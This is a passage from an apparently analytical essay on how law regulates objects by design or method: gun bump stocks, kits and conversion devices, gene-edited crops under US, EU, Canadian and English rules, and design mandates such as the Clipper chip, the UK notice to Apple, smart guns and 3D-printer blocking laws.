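It is even harder to tell which part of the reform mattered. Every state adopted the ban, the buyback, licensing and registration at about the same time, so there is no state with only the ban to compare with the others. If mass shootings fell, the reason could be that dangerous people could no longer get semiautomatic rifles, or that they could no longer get a licence for any gun.

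Australia tightened its laws again after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025. One of the gunmen was a licensed owner with six registered guns. New South Wales capped most owners at four guns, and in January 2026 the federal parliament approved a new national buyback and stricter checks on licence applicants.

### Bump stocks

The bump stock posed a serious difficulty for the American definition of a machine gun. This accessory lets a semiautomatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. Recoil pushes the rifle back, which releases the trigger. The shooter's non-trigger hand then pushes the rifle forward, so that the trigger bumps against a stationary finger and the rifle fires again.

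An ordinary person can fire an AR-15 about 60 times a minute, and a professional sport shooter up to 180 times. A bump stock raises the rate to between 400 and 800 rounds a minute, close to the 700 to 950 of the military's M16 in automatic mode.

ATF had concluded more than ten times that bump stocks did not turn rifles into machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people. Members of Congress proposed bans, but none passed. In 2018 ATF reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that only legislation could achieve it. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued.

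The Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that, first, the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still has to reset before every shot, so each shot comes from a separate "function of the trigger". Second, the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the right amount of force. ATF had argued that someone firing a machine gun also has to keep pressing the trigger. Thomas answered that pressing the trigger is the single function in the definition, while pushing the rifle forward is an additional action.

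Thomas also thought ATF's position was inconsistent. A practised shooter can bump fire an ordinary rifle without an accessory, yet ATF agreed that an ordinary rifle was not a machine gun.

In her dissent, Sotomayor read "function of the trigger" as the shooter's act of starting the gun firing. She had good historical evidence, since the phrase came from the president of the National Rifle Association, who told Congress in 1934 that a machine gun keeps firing after "a single pull of the trigger". On her reading, a shooter who pulls once and then keeps up the pressure does the same thing with either weapon.

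Justice Samuel Alito voted with the majority, but he accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He thought the remedy was for Congress to amend the law, which it had not done in the nearly seven years between the Las Vegas shooting and the ruling.

Congress was worried about rapid fire and used trigger function as a proxy for it. The proxy worked while only machine guns could fire that fast. The majority noted that Congress could have based the definition on rate of fire, but that rate depends partly on the shooter's skill.

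Forced-reset triggers raise the same issue. They use the movement of the gun's own parts to push the trigger forward after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pressing can fire very quickly. ATF classed some of them as machine guns, but in July 2024 a federal judge in Texas rejected that classification, relying on *Cargill*. In May 2025 the Justice Department settled with the main manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers, allowing it to keep selling them for rifles, and the company promised not to develop them for pistols. Some states still ban these triggers.

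### Kits and unfinished frames

Nine months after *Cargill*, ATF won a case about a different definition, that of a "firearm" in the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act requires gun businesses to get a license, keep sales records, mark guns with serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. These duties apply to any weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, "is designed to" do so or "may readily be converted to" do so, and to the weapon's frame or receiver.

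Companies began selling kits of parts that customers could assemble into guns at home. Some sellers maintained that the kits were not firearms and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to kits and unfinished frames that people could readily complete.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion considered a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Gorsuch reasoned that people often call an unfinished manufactured object by its finished name, such as calling a box of unassembled parts a table. He also noted that the Act counts a starter gun, which normally fires blanks, as a weapon. A person with no special knowledge can convert a starter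 gun in under an hour, so he concluded that a kit that takes less time must qualify too.

Kits that take enough time or skill to finish may fall outside the Act, but the Supreme Court did not say in its ruling how much is enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that honest sellers would struggle to tell whether the Act covered their kits. He was partly reassured because the government can punish most violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful.

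Four justices, including Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, were in the majority in both cases, and the statutory texts largely explain why. The 1968 definition includes objects that are not yet working guns if someone can readily convert them. The machine-gun definition also covers conversion parts, but only if the converted weapon fires more than one shot by a single function of the trigger. A rifle with a bump stock does not meet that condition, however easy the stock is to fit.

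ATF's past practice also helped it in the kit case, because it had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, but hurt it in the bump stock case, because it had repeatedly said that bump stocks were legal. The challengers to the kit rule also had a harder task because they attacked the rule as a whole, so a single type of kit that the Act clearly covered was enough to defeat them.

In the years before the rule, the number of recovered home-finished guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, that law-enforcement agencies sent for federal tracing rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF later reported 27,490 for 2023. Some of the increase may be because police got better at recognising and reporting these guns, and the totals do not separate printed guns from those made from kits. The government told the court that attempts to trace the guns' owners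 almost always failed. Some states are considering or passing laws that would require 3D printers to block gun designs.

### Conversion devices

Small devices, often called switches, can make some semiautomatic pistols fire automatically. Their sellers cannot rely on *Cargill*, because a pistol fitted with a switch fires repeatedly with one press of the trigger. The switches themselves have long counted as machine guns under the 1934 Act.

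Conversion devices are nevertheless spreading. ATF reported that police recoveries of them rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. The 1986 freeze worked partly because machine guns were scarce and expensive, but 3D printing has made conversion devices cheap. The rule covers the right object, but the police cannot easily keep it out of people's hands. This resembles the kind of obsolescence that Bennett Moses attributes to the cost of enforcement.

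Several states have responded by restricting the pistols that accept the devices. California's ban on dealer sales took effect on 1 July 2026, and the US Justice Department sued the state the same day. According to CalMatters's summary, the bill covers a semiautomatic pistol with a "cruciform trigger bar", a cross-shaped internal part, if someone can readily convert the pistol by hand or with common household tools. Glock pistols are the main target. *California Bans Glock-Style Handguns as DOJ Sues Over Switch Conversion Law* (Rosales, 2026) reports that existing owners can keep their pistols and sell them privately through a dealer.

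The California law also requires gun businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent people from installing converters on their products, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025).

A definition that names one part gives manufacturers a reason to change that part. That may be welcome here, since legislators wanted pistols that don't accept a switch. The campaign group Everytown presents this as an advantage in *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, because manufacturers can sell their pistols again once they fix the design. Glock announced design changes soon after California passed the law, although NRA-ILA (2026) notes that the company denied the law was the reason. If people find a way to convert pistols without a cruciform trigger bar, California will have to amend its definition.

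New York and Connecticut chose broader wording. New York's law of May 2026 bans sales of any semiautomatic pistol that people can "readily" alter into a machine gun by hand or with household tools. Gun-rights groups challenged it in August (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). Connecticut's law covers new pistols that people can "readily" convert. Glock sued, arguing that the law should not apply to its pistols and, if it did, was too vague to be constitutional (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). The company also complained that state officials gave no clear answer when it asked which pistols were illegal.

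Early court rulings have differed. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban at the start of October 2026 (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). Days later, another federal judge let a similar Maryland law stand while the case continued (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*). Maryland's ban is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

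## How it was made or what it does: genetically modified crops

Legislators restrict guns according to their parts or how they fire. They can also regulate crops according to how breeders made them. A process trigger brings a plant under the law because someone used a particular technique, such as splicing in DNA from another species. A product trigger does so because of the plant's traits, such as surviving a weedkiller, whatever technique produced them. Both triggers are artefact-centred, since a plant's origin and traits are properties of the plant.

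Whether to regulate a crop by how it was made or by what it does mattered less before gene editing, when splicing was the main way to engineer crops. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, in 2012 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell often loses or swaps a few nucleotides (DNA letters) while repairing the cut. Sunlight and older breeding methods cause the same kind of changes, but not at a chosen point.

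A breeder could use CRISPR to delete five DNA letters from the lettuce gene for an enzyme that turns cut leaves brown. The plant would contain no DNA from another species, and a conventional breeder with enough seedlings and patience might find the same deletion. Regulators in Washington, Brussels and Ottawa would have treated this lettuce quite differently.

### The American plant-pest trigger

The White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986. It divided the work among three agencies under laws they already administered. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) protects plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including those that engineered plants produce, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees food and feed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*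 (2026), a central principle is that agencies regulate products based on their characteristics and risks, not how they were made.

The USDA's own 1987 rule did not follow that principle. The department had authority over plant pests, organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. Its inspection service, APHIS, therefore presumed that an engineered plant might be a pest if the developer had used a pest to make it. Most engineered plants met that test because the main technique of the time used plant-pest material to carry in the new genes, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains. The usual carrier was *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into their cells.

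Developers of these plants needed a permit to move them between states or grow them outdoors. From 1993 they could instead notify APHIS if the crop met certain criteria. To sell it freely, a developer had to petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the crop posed no plant-pest risk.

The trigger was a poor proxy for danger, because using *Agrobacterium* does not turn a crop into a pest. Developers could also avoid the trigger by changing tools. A gene gun shoots DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells and needs no bacterium. The lawn-care company Scotts used one to make a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the common weedkiller glyphosate, and the grass contained no DNA from a plant pest. In 2011 APHIS concluded that its genetic engineering rules did not cover the grass, although a grass that spreads easily and survives a weedkiller is a more obvious worry than most of the crops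 the rules did cover.

Gene editing gave developers another way to avoid the trigger. They could send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry, and APHIS generally answered no if the finished plant contained no pest DNA. This made a large difference for two foods that resist browning. Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a small Canadian company, engineered an apple by adding DNA that suppresses the browning enzyme. It petitioned APHIS in 2010 and got approval in 2015. Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to disable a gene for the same kind of enzyme in a mushroom. In April 2016, within months of the inquiry, APHIS replied that its rules did not cover the mushroom. The edited lettuce would have received the same answer.

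### Directive 2001/18 and the 2018 ruling

The EU's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), Directive 2001/18, explicitly covers organisms based on how they were made. An organism is a GMO if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempts organisms made by certain techniques, including mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations and keep the useful ones. Breeders had done this for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, and legislators exempted techniques with a long record of safe use.

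If a plant is a GMO and is not exempt, its developer needs consent for field trials and then authorisation to sell it. The application must include an assessment of risks to health and the environment and a plan for monitoring the crop afterwards. Traceability and labelling duties apply throughout the supply chain.

CRISPR also causes mutations, so its users could argue that they were practising mutagenesis. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups argued that the exemption did not cover the new methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed, holding in case C-528/16 that the directive applied to organisms made by mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. The Court reasoned that the risks might be similar to those of splicing in foreign genes, and that a wider exemption would undermine the directive's precautionary purpose.

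The edited lettuce therefore needed full authorisation, while a lettuce with the same mutation from chemically treated seed needed none, even though the chemicals would probably have caused many other mutations. The ruling was a defensible reading of the text, but it made authorisation depend on the age of the technique. In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the law was not fit for regulating some plants made by the new methods.

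### Canada's plants with novel traits

Canada has used a product trigger since the 1990s. Its Seeds Regulations require an environmental assessment before anyone releases a plant with a novel trait, roughly one that is new to the species as grown in Canada and could affect the environment. The rule applies regardless of breeding method, and officials have assessed herbicide-tolerant canola produced by chemical mutagenesis as well as canola with spliced genes. Health Canada separately reviews novel foods.

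Canada was able to address gene editing through guidance, without a new law. The guidance, issued for foods in 2022 and for plants in 2023, confirmed that using an editing tool does not by itself make a plant or food novel. The edited lettuce would probably need no approval, because slower browning is unlikely to harm the environment or make the lettuce less safe to eat. If the same edit had made the lettuce tolerant of a weedkiller, the breeder would have had much more reason to expect a review.

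The Canadian rule's weakness is that it is vague. Laboratory records can show whether a breeder used CRISPR, but deciding what counts as "novel" takes judgement, and the breeder has to decide first. Glock has a similar complaint about the word "readily" in Connecticut's pistol law. The Canadian rule also places a burden on conventional breeders that they don't face in the United States and Europe.

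### The SECURE rule, 2020 to 2024

APHIS spent more than 15 years trying to replace its 1987 trigger. In 2004 it announced that it might also consider whether engineered plants could become noxious weeds, a power that Congress had given the department in 2000. Several well-publicised cases of engineered crops cross-pollinating ordinary ones added to the pressure for change, and in 2008 Congress ordered better record-keeping and better responses to unauthorised releases. APHIS proposed a new rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It withdrew another proposal in 2017, after receiving 203 comments.

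The rule APHIS finally adopted in May 2020, known as SECURE, focused on the plant's properties. It exempted certain engineered plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, as well as plants whose combination of crop, trait and biochemical mechanism the agency had already cleared. Other plants went through a new review of whether they posed a plausible pest risk. The breeder of the edited lettuce could decide without telling anyone that the plant was exempt, or ask APHIS for written confirmation.

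Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued, and the agency's earlier statements helped them. In 2017 APHIS had written that evaluating plants only for pest risk "is not sufficient to properly identify all risks", but the 2020 rule still left out the noxious-weed power. On 2 December 2024 the federal court in California held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, and vacated SECURE. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* records that the agency restarted its old procedures in stages between January and March 2025 and that decisions already made under SECURE remained valid.

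American law thus returned to a test that depends largely on whether the developer used a plant pest, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*. The edited lettuce is hardly affected, since it falls outside both versions of the rule. Developers of spliced plants with traits APHIS already knew well lost the most, because they again have to petition for each new plant. In October 2026 APHIS was still deregulating plants individually, including an African marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

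The government wants to change the rule again. In May 2026 the USDA asked, in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), whether it should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all, and whether its general rules on plant pests could replace the special rules for engineered organisms. The Weed Science Society of America opposed the move in its response, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), at least until the office that runs the general rules has a comparable science-based framework.

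### Europe's limit on the number of changes

The EU took almost eight years to amend its law after the 2018 ruling. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June, covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material from the same species or one that breeders could cross with it. Plants that contain DNA from any other species remain under the old GMO law.

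The regulation creates a category 1 for plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within these limits:

| What the authorities check | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Letters inserted or substituted in one targeted change | 20 |
| Letters deleted in one targeted change | none |
| Targeted changes within one protein-coding sequence | 3 |
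| DNA inserted from the breeders' gene pool | any length, but it must be continuous and generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes |
| All changes together | 20 per monoploid genome (one basic set of chromosomes) |
| Intended traits | no tolerance to herbicides and no production of a known insecticidal substance |

The overall limit rises with the number of chromosome sets because plants with more sets have more copies of each gene to edit. Bread wheat has six sets and lettuce has two, so wheat's limit is three times as high. The edited lettuce is far below every limit. It could still qualify if its breeder deleted thousands of letters at one point, but a single substitution of 21 letters would put it in category 2 unless the new sequence came from the breeders' gene pool.

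Like the old limits on encryption keys, these numbers are a proxy. They measure how closely a plant resembles the results of conventional breeding, which is only loosely connected to safety. Changing one DNA letter can alter a protein more than making 20 changes elsewhere in the genome does. The legislators partly addressed this problem by excluding two kinds of trait and leaving other safety laws in force. For example, if an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food still needs a risk assessment under the EU's rules on novel foods.

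EUbusiness, a news site, describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by what they "finally look like genetically". That is how the regulation classifies edited plants, but the breeding method still determines which plants it classifies, so nobody counts the mutations in a lettuce from irradiated seed. The exclusion of herbicide tolerance likewise affects only plants made by the new techniques, even though the regulation's preamble acknowledges that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

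A breeder who wants category 1 status must submit DNA data and evidence linking each change to the intended trait. A national authority checks the request if field trials in the EU come first; otherwise, the check happens at EU level. Once a plant has the status, its conventionally bred offspring keep it without another check. Category 2 plants still need authorisation under the GMO rules, although regulators can adjust the data they demand to the risks of each plant. Member states can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

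The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission must first adopt detailed rules on applications and checks, and it collected public evidence for them in September 2026. The old law still applies to edited plants until 2028, so the update lag will have lasted ten years from the ruling and 16 from the description of CRISPR. Later corrections could come faster, because the Commission can amend the numerical limits itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. To do so, it must publish scientific evidence that the limits no longer reflect what occurs in nature or conventional breeding.

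England moved sooner, passing its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023. The Act covers both plants and animals, and its implementing regulations for plants took effect in November 2025. These regulations treat plants in a similar way to the EU's category 1, according to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The department adds that shops in Scotland and Wales may sell precision-bred products from England, but farmers in those countries may not grow the crops. Northern Ireland currently allows neither.

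The hypothetical lettuce would have faced the following requirements. The second column shows what a developer would have needed if the same trait had come from spliced DNA.

| Place | Same trait from spliced DNA | Edited lettuce before the reforms | Edited lettuce in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | permit or notification, then a petition | none if no plant-pest DNA remained | the same, after four years of SECURE exemptions |
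| EU | full GMO authorisation | disputed until 2018, then full authorisation | full authorisation until July 2028, then a category 1 check |
| England | full GMO authorisation | as in the EU | a check of precision-bred status and a separate food authorisation |
| Canada | assessment if the trait is novel | assessment if the trait is novel | the same, so probably none |

### Approval costs and small developers

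In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies for their trade association. It estimated that bringing one engineered trait to market cost an average of $136 million and took 13 years. About $35 million of that went on regulatory testing and registration. The industry had an interest in a high figure. The estimate also covered crops that needed approval in several countries, so no single country's regulatory trigger accounts for the full $35 million. Even a fraction of that sum would be more than most universities and small seed companies could afford, particularly for a vegetable with modest sales.

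Okanagan, a small company, got its apple through the American petition process, but it had to wait nearly five years. Yang's mushroom needed only a letter to APHIS. The USDA reported that certain reviews under SECURE took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of applicants. These figures suggest that an easier route attracts smaller developers, but the 41-day average covered only some reviews, and small firms may have turned to gene editing because it is cheap. In 2026 the USDA was still asking whether either of its rules had placed a disproportionate burden on small developers.

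Easier approval might not be enough to open the European market to gene-edited crops. European breeders worry that large companies will hold patents on edited traits. The 2026 regulation requires applicants to disclose the relevant patents they know of and the Commission to study the effects, but it leaves the patents in place. Wary consumers may also discourage investment, even if authorisation is cheap.

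### The case for asking about the method

Defenders of process triggers argue that nobody can list every harmful trait in advance, so an unfamiliar technique is reason enough for review. Testbiotech (2025), a German group critical of genetic engineering, says that CRISPR's biological effects are often quite different from those of conventional breeding. In its view, limits on the number and size of changes would let plants with characteristics "new to nature" escape review. Gene editing can, for instance, alter every copy of a gene at once, which random mutation rarely does.

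The USDA replies that decades of reviews have not revealed a distinct set of risks in engineered plants. This is substantial evidence about plant pests but weaker evidence about weeds, wildlife or food, because APHIS was looking for pest risks, and in 2017 it considered that search too narrow. Another reply is that older mutagenesis scatters unplanned changes through the genome, yet regulators accept it without review. This is inconsistent, but a government could fix it by reviewing either more plants or fewer. Uncertainty about the technique is a weak reason to require full authorisation for a deletion of five DNA letters that already exists in nature, but a better reason to review plants with many simultaneous edits, which is roughly where the EU has drawn its line.

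Traceability is another reason to record the method. If a problem appears later, regulators need to find the affected crops, and exporters need to know what they are shipping to countries with stricter rules. American grain traders worried that SECURE's exemptions would disrupt trade because the rule was not transparent enough. But the EU's network of GMO laboratories concluded in 2023 that no test can distinguish an edited product from a natural or conventionally bred one with identical DNA, so a border inspector could not prove how the edited lettuce was made. In such cases a process trigger works only if developers keep honest records and pass them on. Enforcement therefore depends on duties placed on people, even though the trigger is artefact-centred.

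Some consumers object to genetic engineering whatever its risks, and want to be able to avoid it. A statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the European Parliament of failing consumers, farmers and breeders when it approved the new regulation. The regulation requires a public database of category 1 plants and labels on their seed, and bans the plants from organic farming. It does not require a label on the food, so shoppers who want to avoid edited lettuce will have to buy organic or rely on voluntary labels.

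Consumer choice is a good reason to record and disclose how a crop was made, but a poor reason to require a risk assessment. A legislature can require labels based on the method and safety reviews based on the plant's traits. The EU has partly done this by keeping the seed label for category 1 plants while dropping the authorisation requirement.

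## Building the control into the product: encryption and guns

Laws on modified crops determine which plants need approval but leave their design to the breeder. A design mandate goes further by requiring a developer or service provider to give a product a certain capability or prevent it from performing certain tasks. For example, a phone company may have to make its network tappable, and a printer manufacturer may have to make its printers block gun designs. The duty falls on the developer or provider, who fulfils it by changing the product.

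A mandate to build a control into a product can restrict people who would ignore a rule addressed to them, but it also exposes every customer to any flaw in the control.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed putting the Clipper encryption chip into telephones. The chip would give callers strong encryption but let police with legal authority listen in through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. The government planned to split each chip's permanent key in half between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, so that neither could unlock a call alone (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015).

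Two Clipper phones would agree on a new key for each call. Each chip encrypted that call key with its own permanent key and sent the result, with the chip's serial number, in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police who had recorded the call would use the serial number to request both halves of the permanent key. With these they could recover the call key and decrypt the conversation.

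The encryption itself was good. The National Security Agency chose a method called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. A panel of outside experts estimated that it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, which gives 36 years if computer speed doubles every 18 months. But Skipjack was secret, so other cryptographers could not examine it, and only manufacturers working with the government could use it.

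Clipper was never compulsory. The government planned to buy large numbers of the phones and hoped the rest of the market would follow. Many critics expected the government to ban other encryption if that failed.

Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Diffie, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, pointed out that it had freed people from the need to trust a third party with their keys, and that escrow brought that need back. Companies disliked an expensive chip with a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. The government still adopted the standard for its own purchases in February 1994. A month later, a CNN/Time poll found 80% of Americans opposed to it.

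In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while preventing police access. The receiving chip checked whether an access field was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could have a computer generate false fields until one passed. Kehl and colleagues probably give this flaw too much weight when they call it the final blow to Clipper. Anyone determined enough to forge access fields could have used PGP, an encryption program that Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991. A more basic problem was that private customers had little reason to buy Clipper.

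### The interception law of 1994

The American wiretap statute of the same year, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, is compulsory. The FBI feared losing the ability to tap phones as carriers replaced analogue exchanges with digital ones. The Act requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them without exposing other customers' calls, but it does not let the police dictate a particular design. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

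Privacy groups won an important exemption, under which a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Customers are still free to encrypt their own calls, and carriers do not have to stop them.

This mandate has lasted far better than Clipper. A limited number of carriers ran the networks, customers could not alter the exchanges, and anyone who wanted an ordinary phone line had to connect through an exchange. Its main gap is now encrypted messaging, where the carrier can hand over only scrambled data. Congress accepted a version of that gap in 1994, when few people used encryption.

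The interception systems have also attracted intruders. In 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers switched on dormant interception software in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telephone and internet companies. The hackers copied some information that police had requested under court orders. They also took large numbers of call records, which carriers keep for their own purposes, so only part of the damage can be attributed to the 1994 law. That December, federal officials advised people at high risk of being spied on to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read.

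### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary impose a design mandate on a single company through a "technical capability notice", which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company generally may not reveal that it has received a notice.

By default, Apple holds the keys to the data customers store in its iCloud service, so it can hand over that data when the law requires. Under an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of the data exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data, even under a court order.

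The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Britain had served a notice on Apple. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, and it challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. The Home Secretary wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April and named the parties (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025).

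American politicians objected to the notice because it reportedly covered American customers too. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that the government had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

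The judgment of 19 November 2026 dealt with secrecy. The Home Secretary argued that publicly confirming a notice would damage national security, and that ministers had consistently refused to confirm or deny it. The Times, however, had attributed its confirmation of the order to "Home Office sources", and the Financial Times had cited senior British officials (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). According to *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026), the government's own inquiries had identified no source, but the government gave the judges no details of them. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. It had also let Apple discuss the matter with the US Attorney General and Vice President. The judges concluded that the government had not shown that confirmation would do any harm, and confirmed that Apple had received a notice.

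The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its text remains secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the judges can hear two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and the other whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second point, the power would be closer to the 1994 American law, which leaves carriers free to offer encryption they cannot undo.

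News reports disagree about whether Apple obeyed. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* says that Apple withdrew it "rather than comply". Both are partly right, because the withdrawal keeps new British customers on the version that Apple can read but gave the government no access to the data of customers elsewhere or of Britons who already used the setting. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 new British users still could not turn the setting on. Apple had told existing users they would have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but had set no deadline.

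### Police access and the engineers' objection

A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". Police may be unable to open a phone they have seized, so a suspect's cloud backup may be the only readable copy of the evidence. In the government's view, a company should not be able to put that evidence beyond a court's reach by changing a product's settings.

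Security engineers reply that an access system works for anyone who obtains the right credentials or finds a flaw in it. An intruder who obtains a company's keys can read many customers' data at once. Companies also sell the same product in many countries, and a government with weaker courts can demand whatever access Britain gets. The Greek and American intrusions show that intruders do exploit these systems, but not how often.

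Defenders answer that splitting keys between agencies, as Clipper did, makes abuse by one official harder. But it does little about bugs in the software. The spokesperson also said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it already had. This is a fair point about customers who kept the default setting, since Apple held their keys before any notice, but a weaker one about people who turned on Advanced Data Protection to keep their keys off anyone's server.

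Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they learned that police had access to one. The history of American export limits partly supports this, since the limits had the most effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. But it also suggests that the most careful criminals will switch, so a mandate may help with ordinary investigations while doing little against the terrorists whom ministers mention first.

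### New Jersey's smart-gun law

Gun-control supporters have tried design mandates too. A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, identified, for example, by a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch. This could prevent a child from firing a parent's pistol or a thief from using a stolen one.

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to encourage the development of smart guns by promising their makers a captive market. Three years after one went on sale anywhere in the United States, the state's dealers would have to stop selling most other handguns.

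The law instead gave opponents a reason to prevent the first sale, since a single shop in another state could start the countdown. In 2014 two dealers, one in California and one in Maryland, dropped plans to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked only near a special watch, after furious protests from gun owners. The Maryland dealer received death threats. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because anyone could fire it if the watch was within about ten inches.

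The restriction on sales never took effect. In 2019 New Jersey replaced it with a law that requires dealers to stock at least one approved smart gun once a state commission has approved a model, but still lets them sell ordinary handguns.

The law's effect on development is harder to judge, because many buyers already distrusted a gun that might fail to recognise them in an emergency, and established manufacturers had little interest in making one. But the law plainly made retailers more reluctant to stock the iP1, the opposite of its purpose. Biofire, a Colorado company, began taking orders for a pistol with fingerprint and face recognition in 2023, after New Jersey dropped the mandate, though one launch is weak evidence that the repeal helped.

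### Printers that refuse to print guns

The newest mandates apply to machines that make guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some cost a few hundred dollars. About a third of American states already restrict home-made guns without serial numbers, but those laws apply to the people who make or own the guns.

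In 2026 New York became the first state to enact a law requiring 3D printers to block the printing of guns. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* requires technology that checks each file with a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" before the printer starts. The machine may proceed only if the software finds that the file would not produce a gun or certain gun parts. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, to help manufacturers develop the software. The law's definition of a 3D printer includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away, so it also covers many machines used in ordinary metalworking.

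In New York, a working group has to recommend standards within a year of its first meeting, but if it decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue rules. Otherwise the state has nine months to write them, and under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* (2026) the ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year after that. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the process will take about three years.

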